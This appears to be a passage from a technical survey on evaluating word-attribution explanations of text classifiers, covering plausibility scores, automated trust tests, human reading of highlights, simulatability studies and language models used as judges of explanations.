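- *Simulatability* is the reader's ability to predict the model's output. The explanation's contribution is the *simulatability gain*, which is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus her accuracy without it.

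Suppose people mark "not" and "good" as the reasons for a negative verdict on "not a good film". The equal-weight fit gives these two words its largest attributions, so its F1 is 1, although "good" has the wrong sign. A reader then uses the attributions to predict the verdict on "not a bad film". They include no weight for "bad", so she calculates 0.725 − 0.55 = 0.175 and expects "negative". If the classifier returns 0.8, her prediction is wrong even though the attributions scored perfectly for plausibility.

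### Scores against marked words

A guardrail is a classifier that screens prompts before they reach a language model. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, February 2026) presents LEG, a guardrail that labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that make it unsafe. For comparison, Islam and Surdeanu trained an ordinary prompt classifier and explained it with LIME, using 1,500 samples per prompt. They counted a word as "unsafe" if its LIME weight exceeded a threshold tuned on separate data. The table gives F1 for the unsafe words, in percent, for the larger version of each system, trained and tested on the same dataset.

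| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | LEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 31.7 | 45.9 | 79.6 |
| WildGuardMix | 33.4 | 39.9 | 75.8 |
| ToxicChat | 17.7 | 21.5 | 66.0 |

LIME's score fell as low as 6.3 when a smaller classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that post-hoc methods are less effective.

Like LIME-LLM's scores, these figures measure plausibility, but here the marks came from GPT-4o-mini rather than people. Islam and Surdeanu asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. If both answers matched the prompt's known label, they kept the words that appeared in both. One human expert marked 50 prompts from each dataset and showed moderate agreement with GPT-4o-mini beyond chance (Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55). LEG learned from GPT-4o-mini's marks, whereas LIME used them only to set a threshold, so part of LEG's lead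 comes from being trained to imitate those marks. Against the expert's marks, the larger LEG scored between 50 and 66, but Islam and Surdeanu do not report LIME's score against them.

Masking the top three words LEG highlighted lowered its F1 for classifying AEGIS2.0 prompts from 87.8 to 37.8, so those words matter to LEG. Without the same test for LIME's words, we can't tell whether LIME chose the wrong words or correctly identified words that the classifier relies on but GPT-4o-mini would not mark.

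### Checking words against the name of the class

Marking words by hand is slow. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to replace the human judge with a program called TOWER. Their hypothesis is that a prediction is trustworthy if the words in its explanation are related in meaning to the predicted class. TOWER works in three steps:

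1. Run LIME on a correct prediction, and keep the top five or ten words that support the predicted class.
2. Compare each word with the name of the class, using five sets of word embeddings. Each set has its own threshold for "related", which Cho and colleagues chose using 32,000 pairs of synonyms and 32,000 random pairs.
3. Combine the results into a verdict of "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "undefined".

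In the newsgroup example from the LIME paper, one set of embeddings gives "Post" a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism", so TOWER would treat the word as suspicious.

Cho and colleagues tuned TOWER on about 1,600 classifiers, many of which they had trained on deliberately corrupted data. In one kind of corruption, they added the same irrelevant sentence to every text of a class, so that a classifier could learn the sentence instead of the subject. As they corrupted more of the data, TOWER's trust score usually fell. For decision trees on the newsgroup data, the score dropped by 0.43 between clean and fully corrupted training sets.

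TOWER did much worse on explanations of ordinary pretrained models. Three of the paper's authors labelled 328 of these, judging 293 trustworthy and 21 untrustworthy. TOWER's F1 was 0.56 for the trustworthy explanations and 0.21 for the untrustworthy ones. A program that labelled every explanation trustworthy would have scored 0.94 for the trustworthy explanations, but would never have found an untrustworthy one. When TOWER labelled an explanation untrustworthy, it was right only 14% of the time.

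About half of TOWER's clear errors came from reviews with the classes "positive" and "negative", which are so general that few words are obviously related to them. TOWER also ignores context, such as the "not" in "not good", an example Cho and colleagues give. In "not a good film", LIME's default weights correctly make "good" slight evidence for "negative". Comparing "good" with the class name could wrongly count that against the classifier.

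### When a good explanation should look bad

The two studies explain implausible words differently. Cho and colleagues assume that LIME is faithful and blame the classifier, while Islam and Surdeanu blame LIME. Plausibility scores can't be used to tell which is right, because a faithful explanation of a bad model should look implausible. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, makes this point about weak classifiers. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, add that even an accurate model may reason differently from people.

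For the newsgroup classifier, a method that highlighted "God" instead of "Posting" and "Host" would have scored higher on plausibility and hidden the fault.

Plausible explanations can also come from a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. Some of its internal signals correlated with the sentiment of 300 film review sentences, and a simple classifier trained on those signals did better than chance. According to the paper, the correlation result would disappear after correcting for the number of correlations tested.

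*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a 2018 test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's output. The researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess. Many methods still produced maps that neatly traced the digit. Only two of the methods tested passed all the checks.

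Neither case involves a surrogate, and LIME's weights should change if someone randomises the network. But LIME returns a ranked list even when the outputs barely vary, and most film reviews contain enough words of praise or blame for some to reach the top by accident. An analyst can test for this by comparing the trained model with copies that have random weights:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

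With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. A low *p* shows that the plausibility depends on what the model learned, but it does not show that the words drove the prediction. The test also requires access to the weights, so someone who can only query a commercial classifier cannot run it.

### What readers see in the highlights

Even a faithful list can mislead if people misread the display. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 100 crowdworkers 150 sentences from Wikipedia with the words shaded by importance. They told the workers that a model was deciding whether each sentence was factual, and asked them to rate how important one of the words was to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was random for 64 workers and came from SHAP for the other 36.

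People's ratings of a word's importance depended on the words beside it as well as its own shading, although only its shading should matter if they read the display as intended. With random shading, people rated a moderately shaded word closer to the importance of the word on its left when both were in the same phrase, such as "New" and "York". Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a strongly shaded one. Word length also affected the ratings of words with the same shading.

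The neighbour effects are probably small. In the statistical model for random shading, the test statistic was 581 for the rated word's own shading, 16 for its length and at most 1.5 for any neighbour effect. Three of the four neighbour effects were significant at the usual 5% level, but only the one for left neighbours outside the phrase would remain significant after a strict correction for four tests. In the SHAP experiment, the clearest effects came from right neighbours inside the phrase, and their direction depended on how strongly the rated word was shaded. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as evidence that such effects exist, and do not claim they are the same in other settings.

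People read in phrases, so they may misread a list of separate word weights. LIME may give "not" and "good" unrelated weights, but a reader who sees both words shaded could easily think the explanation is about "not good". She would then believe the surrogate had captured an interaction between the two words, which it cannot represent.

### Guessing the classifier's output

The most direct way to measure simulatability is to hide a model's prediction and have people guess it. Nguyen did this with a neural network trained on film reviews and newsgroup messages. Crowdworkers saw a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's label, knowing that the network could be wrong. They made more than 15,000 guesses, and the table gives the share that were right.

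| Source of the highlights | Newsgroup messages | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.616 | 0.522 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.740 | 0.798 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.761 | 0.851 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.744 | 0.868 |
| Gradients | 0.790 | 0.851 |

LIME clearly beat the baseline of random highlights. Its advantage was greatest when the network was wrong, because workers then couldn't rely on their own reading of the text. For positive reviews that the network had called negative, they guessed the output correctly 36% of the time with ten random words and 75% with ten chosen by LIME. As in the test of context sensitivity, there was little reason to prefer a surrogate to plain deletion.

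Deletion scores predicted the workers' success only moderately. On film reviews, the correlation between AOPC and the share of workers who guessed right ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on the predicted class and whether the prediction was right. On one group of newsgroup messages, it was slightly negative. In one message from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thanks", "seminary" and "question". All of them were more common in the Christianity group, and removing a few would have changed the prediction, so the explanation scored well by deletion. But it did not help the workers, who could not have known this and guessed "atheism".

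Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people three tasks using product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an unsure answer scored 0.5 or −0.5. A "no preference" answer, where allowed, scored 0.

| Task | Reviews: LIME | Reviews: random words | Abstracts: LIME | Abstracts: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two classifiers from their explanations | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.11 |
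| Guess the predicted class from the top three words alone | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Guess the true class when the classifier is unsure | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

LIME was the best of nine methods at the second task. It scored 0.64 on both datasets even when the classifier was wrong, so its words pointed clearly to the class that the classifier had chosen. But those words barely helped people recognise the worse classifier or correct an uncertain prediction. In the third task, people saw the predicted class and its probability but not the text, and they usually agreed with the classifier. When it was wrong, they scored −0.45 on reviews with LIME's words and −0.43 with random words, so LIME did not cause their mistakes.

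Both studies used small networks from before transformers became standard, on tasks where a single word often determines the label. Readers also answered questions about the same prediction that the explanation covered. An explanation would therefore succeed if it highlighted any words typical of the predicted class, even if the classifier had not used them.

### Predicting answers to other inputs

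A harder test asks what the model will do when the input changes. In February 2026, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease. Each of 18 language models gave a yes-or-no judgement and explained it. Five language models then predicted its answer for a similar real record, one that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. To allow for how easy the predictions already were, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the most it could have been:

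*normalised gain* = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

All 18 models' explanations helped, with normalised gains from 11% to 37% (an increase from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of one third). But between about 6% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. Asked about an unavoidable car accident, GPT-5.2 chose to drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

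Most of the gain comes from having a sensible account of why anyone might give the answer, rather than from the model's self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. A surrogate's list of attributions could likewise improve predictions simply because its words are reasonable, so a fair test would compare it with a list made for a different classifier that gave the same label.

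Mayne and colleagues compare self-explanations to LIME and SHAP, which are also meant to predict a model's behaviour near one input, but they tested neither method. Their result suggests that a surrogate could be scored by giving someone its list and asking what the model will do with changed texts such as "not a bad film". It does not show that surrogates are worse than self-explanations. On a masking test, Teofili and colleagues found post-hoc methods more trustworthy than self-explanations. Self-explanations may do better when a change introduces something new, because a sentence, unlike LIME's list, can state a rule about words or values that the input doesn't contain. The choice arises only when the black box is a language model, because an ordinary text classifier cannot write an explanation.

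The predictors in this study were also language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran a similar test with 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations, a normalised gain of about 5%. That is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Sometimes people abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the new question.

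Language models gained far more from the explanations in the same study. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Hong and Roth compared a language model's answers with people's and found that they matched only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would match about 50%. So if an explanation helps a language model, that is weak evidence that it will help a person.

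### Language models as judges

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (September 2026) used a language model to judge explanations directly. GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rated explanations from LIME, SHAP and three other methods on a scale of 1 to 7. It answered eight questions about each explanation, on topics such as clarity, usefulness for decisions and faithfulness. The explained models were all trained on tabular data. GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with those of 48 people.

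The correlation supports using GPT-5.4 to estimate how people will rate an explanation, at least for tables. It doesn't show that either set of ratings is right. This hardly matters for clarity, because an explanation is clear if its readers find it clear. It matters more for faithfulness, because neither the people nor GPT-5.4 could see how the model being explained worked, and their ratings may share the same error.

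Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues' own checks suggest that GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings do not track faithfulness. For LIME and SHAP, they removed features in order of importance and measured the change in the model's output, much as AOPC does for words. This measure's correlation with the ratings was −0.127, but it should be clearly positive if the ratings are useful. The ratings correlated much better with stability, at up to 0.749. The researchers note that this may partly reflect a general difference between the methods, because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

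The prompt also told GPT-5.4 which method had produced each explanation. The method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the methods' reputations. Researchers could test this by removing the names or by attaching SHAP's name to LIME's output. They could also include explanations of an untrained model. A judge that rates these as highly as explanations of a trained model is not detecting faithfulness. Testing whether the ratings measure usefulness would require comparing them with how accurately people predict the model. Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident but hardly improved, so high ratings from people, or from a language model that imitates them, cannot replace that comparison.
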